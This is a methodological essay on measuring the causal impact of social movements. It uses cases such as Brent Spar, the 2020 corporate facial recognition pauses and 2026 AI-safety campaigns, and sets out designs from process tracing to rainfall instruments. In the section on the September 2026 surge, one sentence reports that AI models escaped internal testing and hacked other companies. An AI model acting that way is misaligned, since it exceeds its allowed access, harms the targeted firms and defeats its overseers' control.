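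Words alone are weak evidence of persuasion, because an opportunist would use them too. In an invented example, 90 percent of persuaded ministers and 60 percent of unpersuaded ones would warn about superintelligence during a month of public alarm. A warning should then multiply by only 1.5 the odds that a minister is persuaded. If 50 percent of persuaded ministers but only 5 percent of unpersuaded ones would back a binding law against their party's wishes, seeing a minister do that should multiply the odds by ten.

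The best evidence is therefore behavior that would disadvantage someone who didn't mean what they said. For a company, lobbying records would show whether it supports or opposes bills that would enact what its leaders call for. OpenAI's statement that it paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, is the right kind of evidence, but would be much stronger if an outsider had confirmed the pause. For officials, useful signs include a bill with penalties, money for inspectors, internal papers that give the same reasons as the speeches, and a position they keep after public attention fades.

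By this standard, the British government's November plan for a cabinet committee and independent checks on developers falls somewhere in the middle, because it is more than talk but doesn't yet bind any company. Andy Burnham stopped short of the ban that ControlAI wants, but that doesn't show he was insincere. Even a prime minister who has been persuaded may think an international ban is unachievable, and ministers who have been persuaded can lose the argument in cabinet.

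A leader who borrows a movement's words can also help the movement later. Once a leader has publicly called something dangerous, opponents can quote the statement whenever the government fails to act, which makes inaction more embarrassing. MPs can now ask Burnham what has happened to his independent checks, and his answers over the next year will be better evidence of his views than the announcement was.

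## What would have happened without the movement

Even if Andy Burnham keeps every promise he made about AI in November, ControlAI's campaign may have had nothing to do with it. When movements claim credit for a change, the argument usually runs like this:

1. The movement demanded the change.
2. The change followed.
3. Without the movement, the change would not have happened, or would have come later or in a weaker form.
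4. So the movement helped to cause it.

Leaflets and news reports are enough to check the first two premises. Campaigners seldom state the third, although the conclusion depends on it.

What a group gains can also have little to do with how hard it campaigned. Amenta and colleagues cite John Skrentny's research on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules, which benefited Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians even though the organizations representing them had made little effort to win them. White ethnic groups campaigned to be included but failed because of how policymakers saw them.

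### Brent Spar

In the summer of 1995, Shell announced plans to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace warned of an ecological disaster and called for a worldwide boycott. Shell's sales fell within days, particularly in Germany, where drivers bought fuel elsewhere. Shell abandoned the plan within weeks.

Giugni points out that nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a member of the political elite, made Shell withdraw, even though few movements have a stronger claim to a victory. One organization made one clear demand, Shell gave in quickly, and a drop in sales may explain why.

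How much this would damage Greenpeace's claim depends on why the third party acted. If a minister telephoned Shell because of the boycott, Greenpeace would still have influenced Shell through the minister, but if the minister had objected all along and would have prevailed without the boycott, the minister would deserve the credit Greenpeace received. The public sequence of events would look the same in both cases.

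Giugni concludes that such problems "can only be resolved theoretically". In practice, a researcher has to explain how the boycott was supposed to work and then check the intermediate steps, such as whether Shell's managers discussed the lost sales before they decided. *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment* (Giugni and Bosi, 2012) follows Charles Tilly in recommending this search for links between particular activities and particular effects.

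### Rival explanations

A movement and the change it wanted may have a shared cause. An accident or a price rise can bring people into the streets and also alarm officials who never notice the protest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. A governor who restricts data centers may be reacting to the same electricity bills that led residents to organize.

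Public opinion can also change policy without a movement's help, because politicians want to be reelected. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, reports Paul Burstein's argument that when studies find a direct effect of protest on policy, it shrinks or disappears once researchers control for public opinion. This objection is serious, but if the movement changed the public's mind, controlling for opinion also removes part of the movement's own effect. It therefore matters whether opinion changed before the movement grew. In Pew's surveys, most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came before most of the new AI groups had grown, which supports Burstein's argument.

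Allies inside government may already have wanted the change, and protest may only have given them a convenient time to make it. According to della Porta, in *Social Movements’ and Civil Society’s Outcomes and Recent Success Cases*, researchers struggle to tell which of many actors produced a policy, and whether other institutions would have enacted it anyway. The target may also have acted in its own interest. A company may drop a product because it was losing money, or hold back a model because it failed internal tests, and let campaigners believe they won.

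The last rival explanation is *reverse causation*, in which a coming change draws people to protest. In January 1989, a demonstration in Leipzig, East Germany, attracted 150 to 200 people. From October 16 until Christmas, between 110,000 and 450,000 marched there every Monday, and the Communist government fell. Giugni argues that without Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the Communist alliance, the marches would not have grown so large and would hardly have had such dramatic results. Crowd sizes would closely match the government's collapse, but partly because people joined once they thought it could fall.

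### Several sufficient causes, or none

Suppose a company withdraws an AI product while a campaign is attacking the product and a legislature is considering a bill to ban it. At least four explanations fit this case. The table shows what the company would have done under each.

| What moves the company | No campaign or bill | Campaign only | Bill only | Campaign and bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the campaign | Keeps selling | Withdraws | Keeps selling | Withdraws |
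| Only the bill | Keeps selling | Keeps selling | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Either one is enough | Keeps selling | Withdraws | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| It takes both | Keeps selling | Keeps selling | Keeps selling | Withdraws |

Observers can see only the last column, which is the same in every row. To judge the campaign's effect, they would need the "bill only" column, which they cannot observe.

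If either the campaign or the bill was enough to make the company withdraw, the withdrawal is *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Removing either one would not have prevented the withdrawal, so the counterfactual test, applied mechanically, would find that neither caused it. Describing the outcome more exactly often helps. The bill alone might have produced a withdrawal in December instead of June, or for a year instead of permanently, in which case the campaign made that difference. Even if the campaign made no difference, it would still have led the company to withdraw if the bill had failed.

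If a bill needed both the campaigners and its sponsors to pass, each group can truthfully say that the bill would not have passed without them.

### When protest needs allies

Giugni distinguishes three models of how movements affect policy. In the *direct-effect* model, a movement changes policy without outside support. In the *indirect* model, it first shifts public opinion or gains allies in government, which then leads to a change in policy. In the *joint-effect* model, policy changes only when a strong movement coincides with either favorable public opinion or allies in government, as in the last row of the table.

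Edwin Amenta and his collaborators developed a related idea, *political mediation*, in the early 1990s. They hold that a movement's organization and activity matter, but that the political setting determines how much these achieve, so no tactic works everywhere. The influence of the Townsend movement for old-age pensions varied greatly over time, though its message stayed much the same.

The published evidence mostly favors these conditional models. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published in leading journals between 2001 and 2009, that analyzed 54 movements or movement organizations. Fifty had at least one positive effect, and in 47 of those the effect depended on other circumstances, such as a sympathetic party in power. Some of the 47 might still have achieved something in a worse setting, because an effect that only shrinks there also depends on circumstances.

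Amenta and colleagues find that movements have more difficulty influencing policies with a great deal of money or power at stake, military matters, and issues on which public opinion is very strong. Frontier AI involves both large sums of money and military interests, while a zoning vote in a small town usually involves much less of either. A campaign for a pause will therefore probably need powerful allies more than the opponents of a single data center do.

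### Whether movements usually matter

Scholars disagree widely about how much influence movements have in general. Frances Fox Piven, and separately Frank Baumgartner and Christine Mahoney, hold that movements are generally effective and account for most important political change. Theda Skocpol, Burstein and Giugni have argued that movements rarely have much influence compared with parties, institutions and other political actors.

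The optimists can cite those 45 articles. Amenta and colleagues judged the movement's influence strong in 18 of the 54 cases and moderate in another 20, or 70 percent altogether, and most of the studies allowed for other likely causes. But almost three-quarters of the cases each concerned a single policy, and the sceptics can reply that showing a movement had some effect on one law is much easier than showing it mattered as much as an election did.

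Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit. If a movement changes public opinion and opinion changes the law, one scholar may credit the movement and another the voters, even though they agree about what happened.

The choice of which movements to study matters more. Researchers prefer large, famous ones, and some of those are famous because they won. Labor, Black civil rights and feminism made up 24 of the 54 cases, and only 3 of those 24 (12.5 percent) showed weak or no influence. Of the other 30 cases, 43 percent showed weak, no or negative influence.

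A rough correction for unstudied movements lowers the estimated share with strong or moderate influence from 70 percent to about 59 percent. It gives equal weight to each of the 34 major families of American movements that Amenta and colleagues count, and assumes that the unstudied families resemble the less prominent ones that researchers have studied. Even 59 percent is probably too high, because the correction leaves out movements too small to count as major, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no influence.

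William Gamson avoided much of this bias by drawing a random sample of challenging groups, most of which still had some success. But he measured whether groups got what they wanted, which is only the second premise of the argument. The 43 AI disputes that Pi and colleagues collected also lean towards well-known cases.

### Facial recognition in June 2020

Three large technology companies stepped back from selling facial recognition to American police within four days in June 2020. On June 8 IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On June 10 Amazon barred police for a year from using its Rekognition software. On June 11 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed its use. By then, civil liberties groups had been campaigning against the technology for two years, and protests had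 spread across the country after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25.

In *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, Rivero (2020) traces the start of the argument to Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They audited commercial face-analysis systems and found them much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. IBM's system had the widest gap, at 34.4 percentage points.

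In May 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police. In July it ran a test in which the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. The ACLU (2020) described Amazon's pause on police use of the software as the result of this two-year effort. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credited pressure from investors.

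#### IBM

IBM had begun to leave the facial recognition business before Floyd's death. In January 2019 it released a million photographs meant to help make the technology fairer. In March, NBC revealed that IBM had taken them from the photo site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. By September IBM had quietly removed its face-detection tool from the services it sold to outside developers. A company representative said IBM had made its decisions over several months and had already told customers, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

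The protests therefore can't explain why IBM started to withdraw, although they probably explain when and how it told the public. IBM (2020) named Floyd in its letter, and the recipients included sponsors of a policing bill that Democrats introduced the same day.

IBM's own interests are a strong rival explanation for its exit from facial recognition. According to analysts cited by WRVO (2020), the product brought in little revenue, so IBM lost little by dropping it. But low revenue doesn't easily explain why IBM was still investing in better data in January 2019 and retreating by September. The criticism it faced between those dates is a better explanation. A person familiar with the decision described it as the culmination of more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates, according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology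 fueled by years of debate* (2020). The evidence that campaigners influenced IBM is good but not conclusive, because an anonymous source close to a company may want to present it as responsive, and IBM also had a new chief executive from April 2020.

#### Amazon

Amazon is the best example of a joint effect. Campaigners had pressed it for two years to stop selling facial recognition software to police, but it paused the sales only sixteen days after George Floyd's death, so their campaign was not enough by itself.

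Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* mentions neither the campaign nor the protests. The company said Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give it enough time. But *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that Amazon did not explain its timing. Amazon's stated reason may be true, but the protests could still have been a cause because they had prompted the policing bill. IBM's announcement two days earlier must also have made it harder for Amazon to say nothing.

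The protests would probably not have been enough without the campaign either. The marchers mainly demanded an end to police violence, and the ACLU had told the public about Amazon's sales to police. The campaign had made Amazon an obvious target, and the protests made it harder for the company to delay. Internal records could still disprove this account, for instance by showing that Amazon had planned the pause before Floyd died.

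Some advocacy groups called Amazon's moratorium a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). They were objecting to how much Amazon conceded, and their objection doesn't count against the influence of public pressure, since a company has no need for a stunt unless it is worried about the public. Piven and Cloward argue that authorities usually withdraw concessions once unrest subsides, but Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021).

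#### Microsoft

Microsoft gave up very little when it pledged in June 2020 not to sell facial recognition to police. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company wasn't supplying the technology to any US police department (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020), and it had been asking for federal rules since 2018 (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*, 2020). Without the protests, it might have made some sales later, but its behavior that June would have been the same. A tally of corporate concessions would still count its pledge as equal to Amazon's.

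As evidence, the three decisions are also closer to one success than to three, because they had the same causes and each announcement put pressure on the next company. They did not end police use of facial recognition. Many departments bought their software from lesser-known companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, according to Inquirer's *IBM quits facial recognition, joins call for police reforms*.

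Even IBM's 2020 exit from facial recognition was narrower than it sounded. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that three years later the company signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a national biometrics database. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment, according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). The letter making that commitment had ruled out "general purpose" products, which left room for a custom one. Any claim that campaigners caused IBM's exit should therefore specify which part of the facial recognition business it left.

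### The surge of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first 48 hours. Americans' overall opinion of AI hardly changed in September 2026, so the surge to explain is in attention and political response.

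One explanation is that people believed Coxon because he was an insider. He had worked at both companies and left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no stake in exaggerating its technology. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Such open agreement from a senior colleague was unusual. But Leike was an insider too, and Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent one, had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI without setting off anything comparable.

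Events explain the timing better. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of development. Two reports on one of the attacks came out shortly before Coxon's post. Sharma wrote in February, before any of this happened.

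Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centers, which had made AI a political problem by September. The backlash may well explain why politicians were ready to speak. It explains the sudden public interest in extinction less convincingly, because in the Annenberg surveys people turned against local data centers without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself.

Chance may also have mattered a great deal. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start from something trivial, such as which accounts share a post first. If that happened here, comparing Coxon with Leike and Sharma may not be very informative, because an identical post a week earlier might have drawn little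 attention.

Of the possible causes of the surge in attention, *organized campaigns* have the least support. Lichtenberg gives groups such as ControlAI no credit for it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that might be expected to favor organized work, also credited the resignation in a headline of its *AI Safety Newsletter*.

Campaigns are much more likely to have caused part of the political response. Lichtenberg lists reactions from four politicians within about 48 hours, but at least two of them had started earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on legislation to pause AI development. The Labour MP on the list appears to be Alex Sobel, who introduced ControlAI's bill on the day Coxon resigned. ControlAI must have drafted the bill before the post appeared, so the resignation can't have caused the bill, though it surely drew more attention to it.

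The surge caused some of that month's activism. A post on the profile page of Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, urged readers to drop everything for a few days, contact journalists and policymakers, and join or organize protests, because events since the resignation had created a rare opportunity. If protests grew in the following weeks, a researcher comparing them with the volume of news coverage might easily credit the protests with the attention that had prompted them.

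Campaigners could still have helped start the surge by spreading Coxon's post. The order in which accounts shared it would be the best evidence. If campaign groups and their supporters did much of the early sharing, they would deserve some credit, but if the post first spread through journalists and other AI researchers, the surge would probably have happened without the campaigners.

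## Research designs that can isolate a movement's effect

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in September 2026 without ControlAI or PauseAI. To estimate a movement's effect, they look for a substitute, such as public opinion a week before a march, a similar county where nobody marched, or a town where rain kept protesters at home. Each comparison assumes that the substitute is close enough to what would have happened without the movement, and critics usually challenge that assumption.

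### Before and after a wave of protest

An *event study* follows an outcome day by day or month by month around the date of an event. If the outcome was steady beforehand and then jumps, the researcher attributes the jump to the event, assuming nothing else changed at the same time.

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including race, guns, immigration and the environment. The waves set off a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. According to the first version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Gethin and Pons identified waves by looking for sudden surges in a database of about 110,000 marches, strikes and other political actions. Unlike much earlier research, this method includes waves that achieved nothing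 as well as famous successes.

Tweets and Google searches about a protest wave's subject jumped when the protests began and returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of Americans who named the subject among the country's three most important problems also rose and stayed higher for three or four months.

Outside events triggered many of the waves, so the assumption often fails. Americans may have changed their views on race because they saw George Floyd die, whether or not anyone marched. Gethin and Pons therefore looked separately at six waves that organizers had planned months ahead: the March for Science, a climate strike and four Women's Marches. After these, views on policy didn't change and perceived importance barely rose. But the planned waves were also smaller, with about 600 protests each compared with 1,800 for the others, so their weaker results don't show that the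 triggering events caused all of the change seen after the other waves.

*The George Floyd Effect* used the same before-and-after comparison to study the police. In all four places it covers, officers' contacts with civilians dropped suddenly after the 2020 protests and stayed lower. Emergency calls in two cities showed that the public had not simply stopped asking for help. The police evidently changed their behavior, but the killing, the protests and the public scrutiny came so close together that timing alone can't separate their effects.

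### Counties with and without protests

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in places that had protests with the change in places that had none. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40 to 46 percent in counties with protests and from 38 to 43 percent in counties without them. Support rose 6 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the estimated effect of the protests is 1 point. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes *parallel trends*, which means both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had protested.

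In the first version of their paper, Gethin and Pons compared counties that had at least one protest in the 30 days after a wave began with counties that had none. Views on policy changed no more in one group than in the other, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than one percentage point. Researchers call this a *precise null*, and it is much more informative than a null result from a study too small to detect an effect.

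The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave after Floyd's death. Nationally, the share of liberal answers to questions about race rose by 4 points. The rise was only 1 or 2 points larger in counties with protests, and that gap was not reliable once Gethin and Pons allowed for other differences between counties. The national figure includes the effect of the killing itself, while the county figure leaves out people who changed their minds after watching a distant march on television. The effect of the protests probably lies between the two.

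Size doesn't explain the exception, since the Women's March of January 2017 drew more than 4 million people without consistently changing opinion. The first version suggested heavy media coverage as a reason, while the revised version suggests that protests that break the rules have more impact than orderly ones. Only one of the 14 waves was an exception, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

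The revision also adds official election results and a record of what politicians proposed and enacted. The Black Lives Matter protests increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues, while the other waves had little effect on party support or legislation. This weakens the argument that protests influence legislators even when the public doesn't notice. The revision found that protests generally provoked no political backlash unless they turned violent.

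Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) got a more encouraging result. They followed gun bills in every state legislature week by week from 2017 to 2019 and found that gun-control bills were more likely to advance when there were marches for them. Many of those marches followed the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in early 2018, and the shooting itself could have moved both marchers and legislators.

### Rain as a natural experiment

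People protest where they already care about an issue, so places with big protests differ from other places before anyone marches. A *natural experiment* avoids this problem by comparing places where turnout differed for a nearly random reason.

On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns are due, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain reduced the share of residents who attended by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average share of 0.16 percent.

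Their main estimate is that an extra 0.1 percent of the population at the rallies raised the Republican vote share in the 2010 elections by 1.9 percentage points. Researchers calculate such a figure by using rain as an *instrument*, dividing its effect on votes by its effect on rally turnout. Here the estimates imply that rain lowered the Republican share by about 1.54 points and turnout by 0.082 percentage points of the population, and 1.54/0.082 is 18.8 points for each percentage point of turnout. The division is valid only under the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that rain affected votes only through rally turnout.

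Madestam and colleagues concede that rain might also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, or changed how the press covered them. Their estimate would then measure the effect of a successful rally rather than the effect of each additional protester, but it would still be evidence that the rallies mattered.

Omar Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment to study the unrest that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, he estimated that nearby violent protest cut the Democratic share of that November's presidential vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the murder, or after most of the unrest was over, had no such relationship with the vote. When he compared similar counties without using rainfall, the estimated loss was 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate may be larger because it reflects places where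 unrest had an unusually large effect, or because rain affected votes in some other way. Wasow also found that nonviolent protests in the 1960s helped the Democrats by about 1.6 points in such counties, but he had no natural experiment for those protests.

#### Objections to rainfall

Weather systems are large, so neighboring counties tend to get rain at the same time. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the 2,758 counties in the Tea Party study provided only about as much information as 5 or 10 independent observations. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found in simulations that when outcomes also follow regional patterns, standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases.

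Madestam and colleagues have a good answer to this objection. They repeated the analysis using rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when rain was just as clustered but there were no rallies. None produced a combined effect as large as the one for the actual rally date. Dickens (2025), in *Do protests work?*, reviewed these tests and found the result slightly weaker than the standard calculations suggested, but still strong.

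Another objection is that rain may affect votes other than through rally turnout, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables linked to the weather. Each is a possible route from rain to votes that bypasses rally turnout, and many are large enough to overturn published results. The tests on other dates help here too, because rain on a day without rallies would also have kept people indoors or spoiled their mood. But they can't rule out a route that existed only on the day of the rallies, such as press coverage.

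Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, concluded from rainfall that the Black Lives Matter protests raised the Democratic vote in 2020, after an initial backlash. Dickens examined an earlier version of that study and found that rain in six of nine comparison periods was also associated with the vote, including a two-week period about a month before the protests began. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested that this was because a wet spring often continues into a wet summer. They also report difference-in-differences results that support their conclusion, but the rainfall evidence alone is weak.

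Dickens, who discloses having donated to PauseAI US and hoping to find that protests work, is 90 percent confident that they work in some settings. This is compatible with the mostly null results of Gethin and Pons, because the Tea Party rallies were unusual. They were the movement's first national event, and many organizers of local groups met there. Those groups then had eighteen months to recruit and raise money before the election. A march may achieve much less if its participants go home without joining anything.

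### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the message. Hoes and Gilardi used this design to study warnings of AI catastrophe. Other researchers use it to test whether a radical group helps or hurts a moderate one. Dickens cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which found that people who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more likely to say they supported the cause.

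These experiments need large samples. If about half of respondents support a pause, detecting a 3-percentage-point effect four times out of five takes roughly 4,400 people in each group.

Message experiments measure how reading a message affects people, but a movement also has to get people to read it. Suppose an article raises support for a pause by 4 points among its readers, and 5 percent of adults read it. National support would then rise by 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Outside the experiment, people also hear opposing arguments, and the effect may wear off within days. Even a lasting change in opinion may not change a law.

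Surveys before and after real protests avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they don't randomly assign who is exposed to the protest. *Protest movements* argues that such surveys of the British public are very prone to bias, because respondents may give the answers they think the researchers want. A comparison group doesn't necessarily fix this, since people who have just heard about a protest may feel more pressure to give those answers than people who haven't.

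### Process tracing

*Process tracing* works on a single case, while the methods above all need many people or places to compare. The researcher writes down what each explanation implies about who knew what, who told whom and in what order, then checks those implications against documents and interviews.

Some traces are more informative than others. A *hoop test* looks for a trace that should exist if the explanation is right. Not finding it seriously weakens the explanation, but finding it adds little support. A *smoking gun test* looks for a trace that would be surprising under any other explanation. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly.

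Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change their estimate. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 20 percent chance that a campaign contributed to a company's decision, then finds an internal memo that recommends the decision because of the campaign. Such a memo would turn up 30 percent of the time if the campaign had contributed and 5 percent of the time if it hadn't, so it is six times as likely in the first case. The initial odds were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by six gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60 percent.

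The table compares this with a hoop test, using invented probabilities and the same 20 percent starting point.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the campaign mattered | Chance if it didn't | New probability if found | New probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun: a memo that gives the campaign as a reason | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Hoop: the managers knew about the campaign before they decided | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

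The 60 percent is the probability that the campaign contributed at all. It doesn't mean that the campaign caused 60 percent of the decision.

The result also depends on the starting point, or *prior*. A sceptic who began at 5 percent would reach 24 percent after reading the memo, and an optimist who began at 50 percent would reach 86 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take the original researcher from 60 to 90 percent. A newspaper story based on the same memo would add nothing, although it is easy to mistake it for new evidence.

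The probabilities are usually judgments, since nobody has a large set of similar decisions to calculate them from. Writing them down is still useful because it shows readers where they disagree. The likelihoods are also hard to set when several causes may have worked together. For example, evidence that a company feared a new law doesn't count against the campaign's influence if the campaign helped produce the bill.

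Andy Burnham's November announcement on AI would be a good case to trace. One hoop test is whether the officials who drafted the four guardrails had seen ControlAI's proposals before the announcement. They may well have, because ControlAI had given the prime minister's office a draft bill, but they also heard from many other people. A smoking gun would be a dated memo advising Burnham to act because so many lawmakers had signed ControlAI's letter.

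Nobody outside the government has seen such a memo, but governments seldom publish advice of that kind. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* warns researchers to distinguish evidence that is unavailable from evidence that contradicts an explanation. Missing records limit how confident anyone can be. If researchers revise an explanation to fit a record that contradicts it, the new version needs fresh tests, because otherwise they could explain away every awkward fact.

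### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Campaigns and their funders more often use two methods from program evaluation. In *contribution analysis*, associated with the evaluator John Mayne, an evaluator lists the steps by which a campaign was supposed to produce a change and gathers evidence for each. The evaluator then considers what else could have caused the change, writes an account of the campaign's contribution, and looks for more evidence where the account is weak. For ControlAI, the steps would be those of its funnel, from the first briefing to a law.

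Evaluators using *outcome harvesting*, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, start with changes that have already happened and work backwards to find out whether the campaign contributed. Evaluators usually ask the campaign's own staff to describe each change and their part in it, then check some of the descriptions with outsiders. The method suits advocacy because campaigners often can't predict what they will achieve.

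Both methods depend heavily on witnesses with an interest in the answer, such as staff who want their work to have mattered and funders who want to have chosen well. A friendly lawmaker may confirm that a briefing was decisive just to be polite. Outcome harvesting can also miss briefings after which nothing happened, because it starts from changes.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, object that methods of this kind give evaluators little guidance on how strongly their data support a claim of contribution. They propose adding the tests and probabilities of process tracing. A statement from ControlAI's staff that a briefing changed a minister's mind would then be weak evidence, because they would probably believe it whether or not it was true. The same statement from an official who opposed the change would be much stronger evidence.

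Evaluators can also ask officials an open question, such as what led them to act, before naming the campaign that is paying for the evaluation. They can ask the campaign to list everything it tried, so that the evaluation includes the failures.

### Which designs suit AI campaigns

| Whose behavior the campaign wants to change | Number of decisions or people | Most promising design |
|---|---|---|
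| Frontier AI companies | A few major decisions a year, in a handful of firms | Process tracing |
| National legislators | Hundreds of people | A lottery for who gets a briefing first |
| The public | Millions of people | Survey experiments on messages |
| Local governments | Thousands of decisions about land and permits | Difference-in-differences |

AI protests have so far been too small for the methods that Gethin and Pons used. The smallest of their 14 protest waves drew somewhat fewer than 30,000 recorded participants, whereas the London march of February 2026 drew between 300 and 500. If waves a hundred times larger had no detectable effect on national opinion, a study is unlikely to detect one from this march. The march may still have recruited volunteers or helped to persuade a particular politician.

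Comparing rainy and dry places won't help much either. The walkout that Irreplaceable led on October 20 suits this method because it took place on one fixed date in 50 cities and campuses. But a few weather systems would cover most of those places, leaving perhaps a handful of independent comparisons. Committed protesters may also turn up whatever the weather. Dickens notes that researchers who tried the method on the 2017 Women's March found that rain didn't predict attendance.

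Frontier companies make too few relevant decisions for any statistical comparison. OpenAI's canceled release and its pause in training are two events at one firm, and there is no similar firm without campaigners to compare it with. Researchers would instead need dated internal messages, drafts and minutes. They could at least state their hoop tests, the conditions a claim of influence must meet to remain plausible, before the records come out. That would make it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the evidence afterwards.

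Legislators are better suited to a randomized trial, because campaigners decide whom to approach. ControlAI could list 400 lawmakers it has never contacted and pick 200 at random to approach first. After six months, a researcher would compare how many in each group had made a speech about advanced AI, asked a question or backed an amendment. If 10 percent would have done so anyway, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise to about 20 percent. The comparison must include everyone ControlAI approached, whether or not they agreed to meet, since those who accept are probably more sympathetic already. Lawmakers in the two groups also talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

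### A county-level comparison for data centers

Local decisions about data centers are numerous enough to compare opposed projects with unopposed ones, but the usual statistics cover only opposed projects. Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review April 2026* (2026) has a similar problem with fossil fuels. It cites a study by Temper and colleagues of several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects. Developers canceled 26 percent of the fracking projects that met opposition, and 39 percent of opposed pipelines stopped, went on hold or lost important investors. The fund, which has an interest in showing that protest works, calls the movements highly effective, but the figures don't show how many projects would have failed without opposition. Neither does Heatmap's finding that about half of opposed data centers were canceled in 2026.

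A researcher could use existing records to study whether local organizing affects decisions on data centers. The sample would be every county, including its towns, where a developer formally proposed a large data center in 2025 or 2026. The researcher would record whether residents had organized before the decision, for instance by forming a group or filing a petition, and whether the local government refused the project. The same records would show how often each county had refused other large developments, such as warehouses and solar farms, before the data center boom.

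| | Large projects refused before the boom | Data centers refused in 2025–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties where residents organized | 15% | 45% | +30 points |
| Counties where they didn't | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

Comparing only the data center decisions would suggest that organizing raised refusals by 25 points. The difference-in-differences estimate is 20 points because it adjusts for the organized counties already being somewhat more likely to refuse projects. With 200 projects in each group and a normal refusal rate of 20 percent, such a study could reliably detect an effect as small as about 12 points. A sample of that size is realistic, since Heatmap Pro had counted more than 270 contested projects by April 2026.

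The main threat is that organized communities differ from others beforehand in ways that past refusals don't capture. They may have more retired lawyers, a stronger local newspaper or officials who already dislike data centers. In Gethin and Pons's study, online interest jumped much more in counties with protests than in others, but roughly four-fifths of the gap disappeared once they controlled for each county's past vote, racial makeup and education. A better comparison group might be counties where residents organized only after a decision had gone through, since those are also places where people organize.

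Residents may also organize because they expect to win. If a council member criticizes a project in March and a group forms in April, the group will appear to have caused opposition that was already there. The researcher therefore needs exact dates to check whether officials were turning against the project before anyone organized.

The projects also differ. A campus that needs a lot of water will attract more opposition, and a council might refuse it even if nobody complained. Comparing projects of similar size, water use and distance from homes would reduce this problem. Comparing counties within the same state would also help, because statewide measures such as New York's pause and the Texas permit freeze affect every county in the state.

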